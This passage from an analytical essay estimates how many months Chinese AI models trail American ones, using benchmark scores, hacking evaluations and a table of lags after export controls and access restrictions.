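GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 7 points on the public bug-fixing test but by 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Developers can tune a model to a public test by training it on similar problems, and Epoch AI thinks open-model developers do this more aggressively than others. But the hacking challenges are also public, and the gap on them is as wide as on PortBench. Difficulty also matters, since the mathematics and science tests are too easy to show much of a lead.

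CAISI belongs to a government that restricts Chinese labs, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Epoch AI's index supports CAISI's estimate, with V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released four days earlier, scored higher, at 151.0. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Small details of the set-up can also change a result. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. This difference is larger than GPT-5.5's lead on those tests.

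The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months, so the lag in hacking ability shrank.

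### Votes and percentages

Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, about 40 more than the best Chinese model. On such a scale, a 40-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

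The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would leave the votes unchanged but turn 2.7% into more than 8%. The American lead had been 0.4% in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, so by Stanford's figures it grew roughly sevenfold in 13 months. Votes are good evidence of what people like in everyday use, but many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

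Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 6% for June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. These gaps are comparable with Stanford's only if they come from the same tests, and none of them can be converted directly into months of lag.

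### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has the highest ECI score of any Chinese model up to mid-August, at 157.3. Its score falls between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, so a post by scaling01 puts the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The post finds a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

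K3 was also weaker at hacking than the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the American models averaged 28.5. It never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness. That is plausible because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a distiller would collect few examples. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into hacking ability.

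Even within hacking, the result depends on the test. In August, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% at writing exploits, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

### Did the lag grow after each closing?

Each time a company or government closed off an input, it created a rough natural experiment. If followers depended on that input, their lag should have grown afterwards.

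The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 for several Chinese models that set a national record. "Lag from releases" is a range, counted from the first American model that scored higher and from the last American record that scored lower. "Lag from trend" counts from the day the frontier's trend line reached the Chinese model's score. The range in brackets reflects the 90% interval for that score but not uncertainty in the trend.

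| Chinese model | ECI | Lag from releases (months) | Lag from trend (months) | Closed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 | 2.2 (1.3–4.3) | o1's reasoning (September 2024) |
| DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3–8.5 | 4.5 (3.3–6.2) | H20 chip sales; full reasoning from Google and Anthropic |
| Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 | 4.1 (1.7–5.8) | |
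| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 | 6.3 (5.2–8.4) | Claude for Chinese-owned companies (September) |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 7.3 (6.3–8.5) | |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8–9.7 | 8.3 (6.7–9.9) | |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 6.4 (4.7–7.8) | Mythos Preview, for approved customers only (April) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.1 (3.1–7.3) | Some Claude Fable 5 answers (June) |

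The lag measured from release dates fluctuates because models come out at uneven intervals. R1 came out 4.3 months after an OpenAI model it beat and 1.1 months after one that beat it, so either figure could serve as its lag. The lag also grows by a day every day until a Chinese model beats the previous Chinese record, then drops suddenly. The trend line smooths out the American releases, but a Chinese model's score is typically uncertain by 2 to 2.5 points, which still makes its lag uncertain by about two months either way.

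The index includes no Chinese model from before June 2023, so it can't show whether the lag changed after the first chip rules in October 2022. The lag shrank after the second set in November 2023. Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4, but in September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was three to four months behind.

The best American score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, so followers had a nearly fixed score to match. The best score then rose by about 6 points a year, which means that an error of one point in a model's score changes its estimated lag by two months. The 90% interval for DeepSeek's best model in May 2024 was 8 points wide, and uncertainty that large could easily hide any effect of the chip rules.

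Comparing Chinese labs with American ones helps separate the effect of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 from that of the chip rules, because the secrecy affected both groups but the rules restricted only the Chinese labs. Anthropic took nearly 12 months to match GPT-4, with Claude 3 Opus, and Meta took 16. Most of the Chinese labs' delay therefore had little to do with factors specific to China, such as the chip rules.

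OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models in a little over four months. Anthropic, an American company that had no trouble buying chips, released its first reasoning model five weeks after R1. OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed both companies, but it evidently didn't hold DeepSeek back more than it did Anthropic.

The trend lag rose from 4.1 months in July 2025 to 7.3 in January 2026, and the ranges of the two estimates don't overlap. This is the clearest increase after a closing of access, and it is consistent with Anthropic's September ban on Chinese-owned customers having hurt followers. But the lag had already started to rise in May, four months before the ban. Chip sales, visible reasoning and access to Claude all shrank within about five months, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered. DeepSeek was also reportedly losing time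 to problems with Huawei's chips.

The lag fell from 8.3 months in March 2026 to 5.1 in July, after Anthropic had begun to restrict its best models. The ranges of the two estimates overlap slightly, so the fall could be partly an error, but there is no sign of an increase. However, Moonshot released K3 only weeks after some of these restrictions, and could still train it on outputs it had collected earlier.

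From R1 to K3, the lag grew by about 2.9 months in a year and a half, or 1.9 months a year. The worked example gave 2.1 months a year if the leader's compute grows fivefold and the follower's threefold. The close match is probably luck, but an increase this slow could have happened even if none of the closings had a special effect.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

All these lags compare released models. If the leader keeps a finished model for $h_L$ months before release and the follower keeps its own for $h_F$ months, then

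$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + h_L - h_F.$$

If an American lab waits three months to release a finished model and a Chinese lab waits one, the true lag is two months longer than the gap between their release dates. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing alone might add a month for American labs. A constant delay wouldn't distort a before-and-after comparison. But if American labs began holding models back for longer in 2026, the measured lag would shrink without Chinese labs getting any closer.

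Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows roughly how large the effect is. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161, when the best public model had 158.6 and the best Chinese model had 150.9. Including Mythos Preview raises that day's gap from about 8 points to 10. It hardly changes K3's lag, because K3 matched only models from before Mythos Preview's announcement.

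OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later, and it had a similar score. The public index was therefore out of date only briefly. The delay was longer for hacking, as Mythos Preview scored 57% at writing exploits in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast used a preliminary K3 score that was almost two points too low, so it probably overestimates the lag slightly. It also can't isolate the effect of restricting Mythos Preview, because Chinese labs could query GPT-5.5 instead.

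### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

Most restrictions on access were also incomplete. Resellers kept supplying Claude's outputs, and smugglers kept bringing in chips. If the lag doesn't grow after an incomplete restriction, followers may not need the input, or they may still be getting it. A lab can keep using chips it already owns, so a sales ban may take a year or more to affect its models. Meanwhile, the follower's researchers improve its methods, which can hide the effect of losing access.

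American followers also lag, even though they can buy chips freely. In July 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154.3 and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 153.9, which put them 7.4 and 7.8 months behind the trend. K3 was ahead of both. A lag of five to eight months therefore needn't come from export controls, since companies with plenty of chips can be just as far behind. The comparison favors China somewhat, because K3 is the best model from many Chinese labs, while Meta and xAI are single companies.

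Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored within a point of it four months later. The Grok estimate is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, xAI would still have used about 12 times as much. The figure for K2 Thinking leaves out the compute used for Moonshot's failed experiments and for producing any distilled data.

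### What would count as evidence of dependence

Each input should leave a different pattern when someone closes it.

| Input | Evidence for dependence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Outside labs in every country take longer to match secret methods than published ones of similar difficulty | They match both equally fast |
| Open weights | When new releases stop, labs that build on other people's models fall behind labs that pre-train their own | Both keep the same pace |
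| Model outputs | Within a generation or two, labs that lose access fall behind in the subjects they queried most | They progress equally fast in all subjects |
| Chips | The lag grows slowly in most subjects, especially at labs with the fewest chips | The lag stays the same while a lab's share of the leader's compute falls |

So far, the GPT-4 and o1 cases fit the "against" column for papers better, though the tasks were too different for a fair test. Nobody has cut off open weights completely. For outputs, the next Chinese models' results in programming and agent work will be a better test, now that Anthropic has strengthened its defences. For chips, a better test will begin in February 2027, when American rules will also limit the chips that ByteDance and Alibaba can rent abroad. If rented chips matter, those two companies should lose ground to Chinese labs that rented few.

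In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would be four months more than K3's lag of five months. In the worked example, a lab would have to lose about 60% of its chips to fall back that far. The estimate for a single model has an error of two months either way, so confirming such a change would take several models from different labs.
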